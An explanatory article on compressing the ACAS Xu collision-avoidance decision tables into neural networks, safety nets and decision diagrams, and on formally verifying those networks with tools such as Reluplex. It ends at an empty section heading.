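The optimisation finds the best decisions for a given set of penalties, but somebody has to choose them. In the small example above, raising the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.03 makes the level ownship wait one step longer before alerting. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe their penalties as somewhat arbitrary. They tested the effect of changing them on encounters generated from US radar data, using a version of the logic that allows for several levels of random movement. When they raised the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of encounters with an alert fell from 96% to 83%, but the share ending in an NMAC rose about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.29%. TCAS did worse on both measures than the logic with the higher penalty, with alerts in 93% of encounters and NMACs in 1.13%.

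Choosing the penalties is also a fitting problem. It has only a few parameters, but there is no list of right answers to fit, and each trial requires a new optimisation and many simulations. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* automates the search. It can fix the NMAC penalty at −1 because multiplying all the penalties by the same positive number leaves the decisions unchanged. That leaves three penalties to choose, for alerting, reversing and ceasing to alert. A program tries a spread of combinations, measures the resulting rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals, and fits an approximation of the results that is quick to compute and helps choose the next combination.

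Another approach is to ask experts which behaviour they prefer, which may be easier for them than giving a number. According to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), the ACAS X developers did this to decide how to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

Good penalties can't make up for something missing from the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that, after six rounds of tuning, an early version of ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. However, it issued 38% more advisories on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the model used in the optimisation didn't include such approaches.

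### Seven variables and 90 million situations

The table that researchers most often try to replace is the horizontal one in ACAS Xu, which advises turns. It has seven state variables, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* gives the number of values that each can take on the grid:

| Variable | Symbol | Grid values |
|---|---|---|
| Range to the intruder | $\rho$ | 41 |
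| Bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's nose | $\theta$ | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | $\psi$ | 39 |
| Ownship speed | $v_{\text{own}}$ | 12 |
| Intruder speed | $v_{\text{int}}$ | 12 |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | $\tau$ | 10 |
| Previous advisory | $a_{\text{prev}}$ | 5 (one table for each) |

Each of the five tables therefore covers

$$10 \times 41 \times 39 \times 39 \times 12 \times 12 = 89{,}799{,}840$$

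situations. With five scores for each situation, the whole set holds more than 2 billion numbers.

The tables would be far larger without the variable $\tau$. The designers assume that turns don't affect vertical movement, so the horizontal table can replace the altitudes and vertical speeds with $\tau$, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The vertical table does the same with the horizontal variables. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos calculated that this simplification reduced the storage for their vertical logic from more than a terabyte to 500 MB.

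The five horizontal tables still take up 944 MB each, or 4.7 GB together. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that an earlier version covered about 120 million situations and needed just over 2 GB. Its designers had already reduced the raw output of the optimisation from hundreds of gigabytes, by a factor of 180, by removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly.

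A phone can easily hold 4.7 GB, but certified aircraft computers are usually much older designs. The latest versions of GE Aerospace's widely used flight management computer have 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 MB so that existing avionics could run the system, because certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive. Ordinary file compression doesn't solve the problem, since the computer would have to unpack the whole table into memory to track several intruders at once.

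Most research uses smaller tables than a complete system needs. HCAS and VCAS, simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical logic, are popular test cases partly because they are open source. According to Christensen and colleagues, the full ACAS Xa and Xu specifications have state spaces up to 10,000 times larger.

### From the table to an advisory

A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. The simplest remedy is to use the nearest point, as Julian and colleagues do with the horizontal table, but this can be quite inaccurate. If the 39 bearings are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 9.5 degrees apart, so the nearest may be off by almost 5 degrees. At a range of 5 nautical miles, that error places the intruder about 2,500 ft to the side of its true position.

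Multilinear interpolation, which Katz and colleagues describe for ACAS X, takes a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points, giving closer points more weight. If an intruder is 30% of the way from one stored range to the next, the first range gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3. With six numerical variables, there are $2^6 = 64$ surrounding points. The system averages the scores rather than the advisories because no sensible advisory lies halfway between "strong left" and "strong right".

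The system also averages over the possible states $s_i$ that fit its imprecise measurements. If their probabilities are $b(s_i)$, it picks the advisory

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s_i)\,Q(s_i,a).$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an intruder will pass safely and a 40% chance that it won't. In the safe case, "clear of conflict" scores 0 and a turn scores −0.01; in the unsafe case, they score −0.50 and −0.05. The weighted averages are −0.20 for "clear of conflict" and −0.026 for the turn, so the system turns. If it had used only the most likely state, it would have chosen "clear of conflict". One known weakness of the formula is that it assumes all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, so it assigns no value to a manoeuvre that would give the sensors a better view.

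With several intruders, ACAS X looks up the scores for each one separately and judges every advisory by its worst score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_n Q_n(a),$$

where $n$ runs over the intruders. One simulated encounter in the 2011 report had two of them. For the nearer threat, the scores were −0.00595 for a descent, −0.00741 for a climb and −0.00601 for no alert. The second intruder was flying away, and no advisory scored below −0.001 for it. The worst scores therefore all came from the first, and the system chose to descend.

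Simpler rules have drawbacks. Following the advice for the closest intruder can send the ownship down into a second intruder below. Adding up the scores counts the alert penalty once per intruder, so the system alerts later when there are more intruders. In 500,000 simulated encounters with two intruders and perfect sensors, 0.114% ended in an NMAC under the worst-score rule, 0.154% under the sum and 0.294% under TCAS.

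All these steps use the scores of every advisory, not just the best one. The penalties that ACAS X adds during the lookup also require every score, because whether they change the decision depends on how far apart the scores are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* describes an exact, very compact version of the table that stores only the best advisory, so it can't handle several intruders. A network that fully replaces the table has to fit five scores for each situation. It also has to be fast, since 30 intruders with several possible states each can require hundreds of evaluations within one second.

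### Why the function is hard to fit

If the scores varied smoothly, a short formula could replace even a very large table. Julian and colleagues tried the shortest kind, a weighted sum of the seven variables. Its typical error was 17.9, about equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly more accurate than predicting the average score every time.

Much of the difficulty comes from the small, narrow regions where the table advises a turn, because the advisory there can change from one grid point to the next. In most situations the aircraft are far apart or moving away from each other, and the table returns "clear of conflict" over large, uniform regions. These regions are easy to fit and dominate the average error, so a network can fit well overall while doing badly on the turns, where *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* finds most of the disagreements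 between network and table. Alerts are nonetheless common in simulated encounters. When Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with the original table, it gave an alert in 55% of them.

The boundaries of the alert regions also have complicated shapes. In the 2011 vertical logic, a climbing ownship below the intruder should normally descend, but if there is too little time to stop the climb and pass underneath, the best advisory is to climb through the intruder's altitude. The best advisory thus depends on the altitude difference, both vertical speeds and the time left, and a small change in any of them can reverse it.

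Usually the scores change gradually across such a boundary and only their order switches, but in one part of the horizontal table they jump. If an advisory is already active and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on their present courses, the designers subtract extra points from "clear of conflict" so that the system doesn't stop alerting too soon. Most penalties spread to nearby states, because each score includes the scores of the states that follow. This one doesn't, because once "clear of conflict" is chosen, it becomes the previous advisory and the penalty no longer applies. The scores are therefore −15 or lower inside a band of states that reaches far from the ownship, and close to zero just outside it. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it can only approximate the edge of the band with a very steep slope, which takes up units needed elsewhere. The edge follows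 from simple geometry, so Julian and colleagues could remove the penalty before training and add it back to the network's output.

Near-ties are much more common. When an intruder approaches head-on, turning left and turning right are almost equally good, and a small error in either score reverses the choice. A network trained to output the turn rate would tend to average the two turns and keep the aircraft flying straight, which is worse than either. Fitting scores avoids that. Near-ties also occur between vertical advisories. In one encounter from the 2011 report, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb, on a scale where an NMAC has a cost of 1. An error of about 0.001 is therefore enough to change whether the system advises a descent.

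When two advisories have nearly equal scores, choosing the wrong one often does little harm. By the definition of $Q$, choosing the second-best advisory once loses only the difference between the two scores, provided that the system chooses the best advisory at every later step. Errors that change from second to second are more dangerous, because the aircraft can start left, then right, and have hardly moved aside when the intruder arrives.

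The two angles cause a different problem because of how they are written as numbers. Bearing and relative heading run from −180 to 180 degrees, and both endpoints mean the same direction. If an intruder directly behind the ownship moves by one degree, its bearing can go from 179.5 to −179.5. The situation has hardly changed, but one of the network's inputs has jumped from one end of its range to the other, and nothing in the formula forces the outputs at the two ends to agree. The jump is in a worse place for relative heading, because an intruder flying in exactly the opposite direction has a relative heading of 180 degrees, so every head-on encounter lies there. Researchers have linked some simulated collisions to jumps of this kind. Giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead would remove the jump but add two inputs.

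The previous advisory is a categorical input, and it can change the right answer even when the geometry stays the same. After "weak right", for example, the table advises right turns over a wider area, to avoid a reversal. A network therefore has to learn five related functions, one for each previous advisory, that differ mostly near the boundaries between advisories, where fitting is hardest. Its output becomes the previous advisory one second later, so an error also changes which of the five functions it uses next.

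Finally, each additional variable multiplies the number of situations. Including a second intruder in the same table would add at least two variables and require at least 100 times as much memory, so ACAS X combines separate lookups instead. Halving the grid spacing of all six numerical variables would also increase the number of situations per table from 90 million to nearly 6 billion. A large part of a network's appeal is that it doesn't have to grow at that rate, but the number of situations in which someone has to check it still does.

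## How closely can a neural network copy the decision table, and can the remaining errors be removed?

Researchers can count a network's errors exactly, rather than estimate them from a sample, by checking its output against every entry in the decision table. They can remove the errors by storing the right answer wherever the network is wrong, or avoid them by compressing the table without a network. But agreement at the table's grid points doesn't guarantee correct behavior between them, where most of a real encounter takes place.

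### Training a network to keep the best advisory

Julian and colleagues began with a single network for the whole horizontal ACAS Xu table. It had six hidden layers, and its roughly 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors. The trained network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. The researchers also tried decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes-or-no questions and store average scores at the end of each branch. Trees of up to 100 MB still gave a different advisory from the table's at more than 6% of the points.

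The network did this well only because of the error measure used to train it. A network trained with the usual measure, squared error, estimates the scores accurately but often picks the wrong advisory. Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at −1.0 and a weak left turn at −1.2, so the strong turn is better. One network estimates −1.15 and −1.05, and another estimates −0.85 and −1.35. All four estimates are off by 0.15, so the two networks have the same squared error. But the first picks the weak turn, while the second picks the strong turn, as the table does.

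An asymmetric loss tells these two networks apart. It adds weight to an error that lowers the score of the best advisory or raises the score of another one, because errors in the opposite directions can't change the decision. Julian and colleagues describe their loss in words and a graph, which amount to this formula for one situation:

$$L = \sum_a w_a\,(\hat{Q}_a - Q_a)^2, \qquad w_a = \begin{cases} 4c & \text{if } a = a^* \text{ and } \hat{Q}_a < Q_a \\ c & \text{if } a \neq a^* \text{ and } \hat{Q}_a > Q_a \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

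Here $Q_a$ is the table's score for advisory $a$, $\hat{Q}_a$ is the network's estimate, $a^*$ is the table's best advisory, and $c$ is a constant greater than 1. The 4 balances the one best advisory in each situation against the four others. If $c$ is 10, the first network above has a loss of 1.125 and the second 0.045.

Where the table advises a turn, replacing squared error with the asymmetric loss raised the network's agreement with the table from 72–74% to 90–94%. Training the network to output only the best advisory was another option, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores.

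As a side effect, the asymmetric loss exaggerates the gap between the scores of the best advisory and the next best. ACAS X adjusts some scores during the flight. After a strong turn, for instance, it lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and the weak turns so that the strong alert doesn't end too early. With the gaps exaggerated, these adjustments changed the network's choice less often than they should have. The researchers fixed this by using the table's best advisory after the adjustments as $a^*$ in training.

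### Forty-five small networks

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was too slow for old avionics computers. Removing connections didn't help enough, because the error rate had doubled by the time 60% of them were gone.

Julian and colleagues then split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ (the time until loss of vertical separation) and five previous advisories, and trained a small network on each part. Only one network has to run in any situation, so the set was 3% faster than the table. In their paper, each network has six layers of 45 units. The public versions that most later research uses have six layers of 50 units, or about 13,000 parameters each.

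They tested the networks in 10 million simulated encounters, against a revised table meant to reduce "split" advisories, in which the system declares the conflict over and then has to alert again:

| Version | NMACs per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
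| With the "clear of conflict" penalty handled separately | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with the in-flight adjustments | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks had 25% more NMACs than the table. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers separately handled the "clear of conflict" penalty, which causes a jump in the scores. Training with the in-flight adjustments removed the rest. The final networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table, but chance could easily produce a difference of 21 in nearly 1,500. The networks still reversed their advisories more often than the table did.

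A network could in principle do better than a table that uses the nearest grid point, because the network's scores change smoothly between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided an NMAC. But that encounter was chosen as an illustration, and the totals don't show how often smoothness helps.

### Where the errors are

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares five of the 45 public networks, one for each previous advisory, with the table point by point. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of the states where the right answer is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of the states that need a manoeuvre.

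An average over all states would hide this difference. Suppose that 95% of the states in a table are "clear of conflict", and that a network gets 98% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 96.1%, but a program that always answers "clear of conflict" would score 95% without ever issuing an avoidance advisory. The average also gives every state the same weight, however often aircraft encounter it.

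The networks' errors probably don't fully explain the low figures. The comparison doesn't establish that the networks were trained on the tables they were compared with, and the sizes suggest they weren't. The table that Julian and colleagues used had 120 million states in all, while the five 2026 tables have 449 million. The 45 networks correspond to nine values of $\tau$, but the newer tables have ten. So the networks very likely learned an earlier version. Some of the mismatches may be places where the designers changed the advisory, and others may be at grid points that the old table didn't have. It is also unclear whether the comparison tested each network only on its own value of $\tau$. If it tested each network on every value, it would have counted errors in situations that another network is supposed to handle.

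For these reasons, 57–70% is a poor estimate of how well a network can fit the current table. Finding that out would require training new networks on it. The general pattern is easier to believe, because turns occupy small regions with complicated borders and were also where training with squared error did badly in 2018. Whenever designers revise the table, the old networks stop being accurate copies, and engineers have to train and check new ones.

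A mismatch is not always dangerous. A weak left turn in place of a strong one counts as an error, just as a turn towards the intruder does. The final 45 networks from 2018 were imperfect copies, yet they had about as many simulated NMACs as their table.

### Retraining a network on its errors

One way to remove errors is to train the network further on the cases it gets wrong. *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, Muraro's master's thesis from the University of Padova, applies this to HCAS, the simplified open-source version of the horizontal logic. A proof tool searches for an input at which the network breaks a stated rule, such as that it must advise a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. If the tool finds one, another program changes the scores for that input just enough to satisfy the rule and adds ten training examples based on the corrected scores.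 The network is then trained for one more round, and the search starts again.

All 40 HCAS networks satisfied this rule after an average of 11 rounds, and their accuracy fell by less than 0.01 percentage points. But the method only removes violations of written rules, and a rule may conflict with the table. Muraro included one such conflicting rule, about turning left after an earlier "weak right". The networks needed 44 rounds on average to satisfy it, and every network that did moved further from the table.

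### Storing the exceptions

A safety net removes every disagreement at the grid points without changing the network. Engineers run the finished network on every entry in the table and list the inputs where it gives the wrong advisory, along with the correct advisory for each. A less accurate network only makes this list longer. In flight, a small program checks the list first, returns the stored advisory if the current input is on it, and otherwise runs the network.

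Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), to compress the tables in a way that regulators could accept. According to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team divided the situations into boxes with table entries at the corners. Proof tools checked whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table's everywhere inside each box, and any box that failed went into the safety net. The test covered 304,000 boxes, all for two aircraft at fixed speeds with no time left until loss of vertical separation. The networks agreed with the table about 95–96% of the time, and the safety nets needed less than 0.2 MB. The team didn't publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

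Christensen and colleagues released the first public safety nets in 2026, for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS. They checked single grid points instead of boxes. They varied the network design and trained each version five times to find out which networks leave the fewest exceptions.

- **Depth:** Three to five hidden layers worked best. Networks with two layers or seven usually left more exceptions.
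- **Width:** Beyond 50–100 units per layer, extra units hardly improved the typical result, but made it vary much more from one training run to the next.
- **Activation:** ReLU did better than two alternatives, LeakyReLU, which lets through a small fraction of negative sums, and GELU, which is a smoothed version. The researchers think ReLU's sharp corners suit the table's abrupt changes of advisory, though they didn't test that explanation separately.
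- **Targets:** They trained some networks on the scores and others on "one-hot" targets, which are 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest. With one-hot targets, the smaller networks typically left at least ten times fewer exceptions.

The last result did not hold in the 2021 study, where training on scores worked better. However, that study tested the alternative on only one network design, with wide early layers and narrower later ones.

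The final safety nets compare as follows (a MiB is about 1.05 MB). The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 40, with three layers of 100 units | 9, with five layers of 100 units |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
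| Size of the exception lists | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list with one byte per grid point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The VCAS average is lower even though the typical VCAS network in the design study left far fewer exceptions than the typical HCAS network. A few of the nine final networks may be much worse than the others, which would lower the average.

Christensen and colleagues report that their totals are almost a thousand times smaller than a 4 GiB table for HCAS and somewhat more than ten times smaller for VCAS, but that table belongs to a much larger version of ACAS X. HCAS and VCAS are small, and the one-hot networks don't reproduce the scores, so a fair comparison is with a plain list of the best advisories, which needs less than one byte per point. Both safety nets are larger than such a list.

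The VCAS total is large largely because of the storage format. Each exception takes up about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough, and the researchers estimate that a better format would reduce the total to 20 MiB. For HCAS, the networks alone take up more space than the plain list. The work is better evidence that the method gives correct answers than that it saves memory, and the researchers also describe it as a demonstration of the method.

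### Testing on the training data

These researchers trained and tested their networks on the same data, which is normally a serious mistake. A network that recognises aircraft in photographs, for example, must work on photographs it has never seen. It may score well on its training photographs just by memorising them, so testers keep some photographs out of training and use those for the test.

The table is different because it is finite and complete. If the network only receives inputs from the grid, there are no unseen inputs, and counting its errors over the whole table gives its exact error rate. Holding back a tenth of the entries from training would only make the network worse at those entries. Memorisation is the goal here. Christensen and colleagues also argue that checking every entry meets several of the European regulator's objectives for learned systems.

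The argument holds only if every input is a grid point. An aircraft's measured position rarely is, so the system has to round each measurement to a grid point before passing it to the network. Without rounding, the network would receive untested inputs, and the usual objection would apply again.

### An exact copy without fitting

Engineers don't need a neural network if they only want to reproduce the best advisory at each grid point. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* does this with a chart of yes-or-no questions, merging branches that continue in the same way.

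Suppose a system should alert if an intruder is closing in and is also either near or at the same altitude. A table of these three facts has eight rows, but a decision diagram needs only three questions:

1. Is the intruder closing in? If not, don't alert.
2. Is it near? If so, alert.
3. Is it at the same altitude? If so, alert. If not, don't.

The diagram gives the same result as the table for all eight rows, because it skips a question only when the answer can't change the result. Its size depends on the order of the questions. If the first question were whether the intruder is near, both branches would need a question about whether the intruder is closing in, making four questions in total.

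For ACAS Xu, the researchers number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in binary. The six numbers take up 30 binary digits, and each question is whether one digit is 0 or 1. They choose the numbering so that neighbouring values differ by a single digit, which lets neighbouring situations, which usually have the same advisory, share more of the diagram. A program then looks for an order of questions that makes the diagram smaller. For one of the five tables, it cut the number of questions in the diagram from 902,180 to 483,638. It placed the questions about $\tau$ last, which suggests that $\tau$ has less influence on the advisory than the other variables and that splitting the networks by $\tau$ may not have been the best choice.

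The researchers turned the diagrams into program code and checked the code against every entry in the tables. The code takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. As with the safety nets, this comparison overstates the saving, because the original also stores five scores for each situation. A plain list of advisories would need about 90 MB per table, and the code is 30 to 50 times smaller than that. This is still a large saving, and it introduces no errors. The public networks are smaller, at about 0.5 MB per table, but they need a safety net to match the table. The diagrams also let researchers check formal properties of the table itself.

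They are fast as well. These are times per decision over 10 million random situations, in microseconds:

| Computer | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, slowest | Diagram, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green (small embedded board) | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| Kria KR260 (embedded board) | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |

On the desktop, the original table averaged 123 microseconds, and it was too large to load on the embedded boards. A version of the diagram on a programmable chip never took longer than 2.2 microseconds. ACAS Xu decides once a second, so any of these methods is fast enough for a single decision. Speed matters more when there are many intruders. At the network's average time on the slowest board, 500 evaluations would take about a quarter of a second.

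### What "exact" leaves out

Both the diagrams and the 2026 safety nets reproduce the table's best advisory at every grid point, but that alone does not reproduce the behaviour of the collision avoidance system.

Between grid points, rounding and interpolation can lead to different advice. Suppose an intruder's range is 30% of the way from one grid value to the next. At the nearer value, the table scores "clear of conflict" at −0.02 and a turn at −0.03. At the farther one, the scores are −0.50 and −0.05. Rounding uses the nearer value's scores, so the system advises "clear of conflict". Interpolation takes 70% of the first pair of scores and 30% of the second, which gives −0.164 for "clear of conflict" and −0.036 for the turn, so the system advises the turn. A perfect copy of the table with rounding would therefore miss an alert that a system with interpolation would give.

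The gaps between grid points can be large. VCAS has adjacent grid values at relative altitudes of 1,000 and 1,250 ft, and HCAS has them at ranges of 48,000 and 56,000 ft. Near the midpoint between two grid values, a tiny change in the measurement moves the input from one grid point to the other and can change the advisory.

It is not entirely clear how far rounding departs from the original systems. Christensen and colleagues write that those systems interpolate, and call their own rounding a deliberate deviation. But the decision-diagram researchers agree with Julian and colleagues that the horizontal ACAS Xu table uses the nearest grid point. If they are right, rounding copies that table's behaviour faithfully, including its sudden changes.

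The boxes of the 2021 study cover the space between grid points, so its guarantee is stronger in that respect. But it is looser where the corners of a box have different advisories, because the network may give any of them inside the box, even one that interpolating the scores would not choose.

A copy that stores only the best advisories also loses the scores, which matter when there is a second intruder. Suppose that for the first intruder a left turn scores −0.10 and a right turn −0.12, while for the second a left turn scores −0.60 and a right turn −0.05. The copy returns "left" for the first and "right" for the second, with no way to decide between them. With the scores, ACAS Xu can compare the worst result for each turn, −0.60 for left and −0.12 for right, so it turns right.

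Adding the scores to the decision diagrams would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger. The researchers leave this as an open problem, and suggest saving space by separately handling the large regions where the advisory is always "clear of conflict". A safety net for scores is also difficult because, with several intruders, whether a small score error changes the decision depends on the other intruders' scores. A list of single-intruder situations where the network picks the wrong advisory would therefore miss some of the errors.

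### When a learned fit is still worth having

For one intruder at a known position, a decision diagram is the better choice because it is small, fast and free of errors at the grid points. The case for a network is stronger when the system needs all five scores. The 2018 networks approximate all five in a few megabytes, and nobody has yet shown an exact version of the horizontal table that provides them in a similar amount of memory. The single network's scores had a typical error of 0.92, against a typical spread of about 18 in the table, and errors of that size can easily change the order of advisories with nearly equal scores.

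A network might also help with tables that are too large for an aircraft but small enough for engineers to check every entry on a ground computer. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the networks still got 99.65% of them right, each would leave 4.2 million exceptions. At 13 bytes per exception, the list for 40 networks would take about 2.2 GB. That is far less than the table would need, but more than four times the memory of the flight management computer they use as a benchmark. The real logic is also more complex than HCAS, so the networks might well be less accurate. A useful safety net at this scale would need much more accurate networks or a much more compact list, and nobody has built one. Decision diagrams would grow too, but nobody has measured by how much.

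Learning has the most to offer where no table exists. ACAS Xu chooses vertical and horizontal manoeuvres separately and combines them in flight, because a joint table would have far too many entries. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, proposes using reinforcement learning to choose both together, which might find escapes that the separate tables miss. The proposal is untested, and without a table to compare the network with, nobody could count its errors or store corrections for them.

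## Can a network's single decisions be proved correct?

A network's single decisions can be proved correct if the network is as small as the public ACAS Xu ones and someone can write down what "correct" means. The best proof tools now settle a standard set of 186 questions about these networks in seconds, while the first tool that could handle them often took hours. Choosing the rules to prove has been harder than proving them, because the reference tables break some of the rules that researchers chose.

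### What a proof adds to a test

Checking a network against the decision table tests it only at the grid points. Even with a hundred values for each of five inputs, which makes 10 billion tests, the network could still give a wrong output between two neighbouring points. A proof covers every input in a continuous region, such as every intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 ft away.

Researchers prove open-loop properties, which concern the network's output for one decision and ignore how the aircraft move afterwards. A property specifies a region of inputs, usually by setting a lower and an upper limit on each input, and a condition the outputs must meet throughout that region, such as "the best advisory is not 'clear of conflict'". A verification tool searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it.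 If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Bounds and cases

An engineer might want to prove that the earlier two-unit network for the absolute value, $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, never outputs more than 1.5 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1.

Bound propagation sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In its simplest form, it gives $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ a range of 0 to 1 each, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both units to reach 1 together, which is impossible because $x$ would have to be both 1 and −1.

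Case splitting removes the slack in the bound by treating positive and negative inputs separately. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the sum lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the sum has the same range. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the property.

Once a tool has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is an ordinary linear formula and easy to analyse. The trouble is the number of cases, which can double with every unit. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most of them can't occur or don't matter, but no simple trick is likely to eliminate them in every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which is the standard evidence that no method is fast on every input. They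 showed how to turn any puzzle of a famously hard type, about whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, into a question about a ReLU network. (Their first author is Guy Katz, not the Katz of *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.)

Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases. Instead of a plain range, a tool can record how each unit depends on $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two gives

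$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1,$$

so the property follows without any splitting. The result is exact here because the $x$ terms cancel. In a deep network, each straight line leaves a little slack and the slack builds up from layer to layer. The leading tools therefore compute linear bounds first, split into cases where the bounds are too loose, and compute them again for each case. This is called branch and bound.

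### Reluplex

Before Reluplex, tools built for this purpose could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. The simplex method starts from trial values and repairs one violated limit at a time until it finds a solution or shows that none exists. It can't handle a ReLU directly because a ReLU isn't linear. Reluplex therefore gives each unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows them to take values that don't match the ReLU function.

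The paper's worked example is a search for an input $x$ between 0 and 1 that makes the same two-unit network output at least 0.5. All values start at zero.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output has to equal the sum of the two units, so Reluplex raises the value coming out of the first unit to 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which a ReLU can't do, so Reluplex raises the value going in to 0.5.
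4. The value going in is $x$ itself, so $x$ becomes 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should.

Everything now fits, and the answer is yes, with $x = 0.5$. Reluplex didn't have to split into cases in this example. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the limits on other units, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units often settled the rest.

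One test compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each. The best of the other solvers answered three.

### The ten properties

The team then wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. In these networks the lowest score is best, the reverse of the convention used so far.

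Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the intruder is at least 55,948 ft away (about 9 nautical miles) and flying at no more than 60 ft/s, and the ownship is flying at 1,145 ft/s or faster, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500. Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 3.4 degrees of the ownship's nose and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with both aircraft faster than about 960 ft/s. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not be the best advisory.

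| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Close intruder ahead, head-on: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 hours |
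| 4 | Close, slower intruder ahead, flying away: "clear of conflict" is not best | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
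| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The researchers treated the two violated properties differently. For property 8, the counterexample was an input where the network's output differed from the decision table. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the team planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they accepted the networks' behaviour even though it violated the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

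### What the tools can do in 2026

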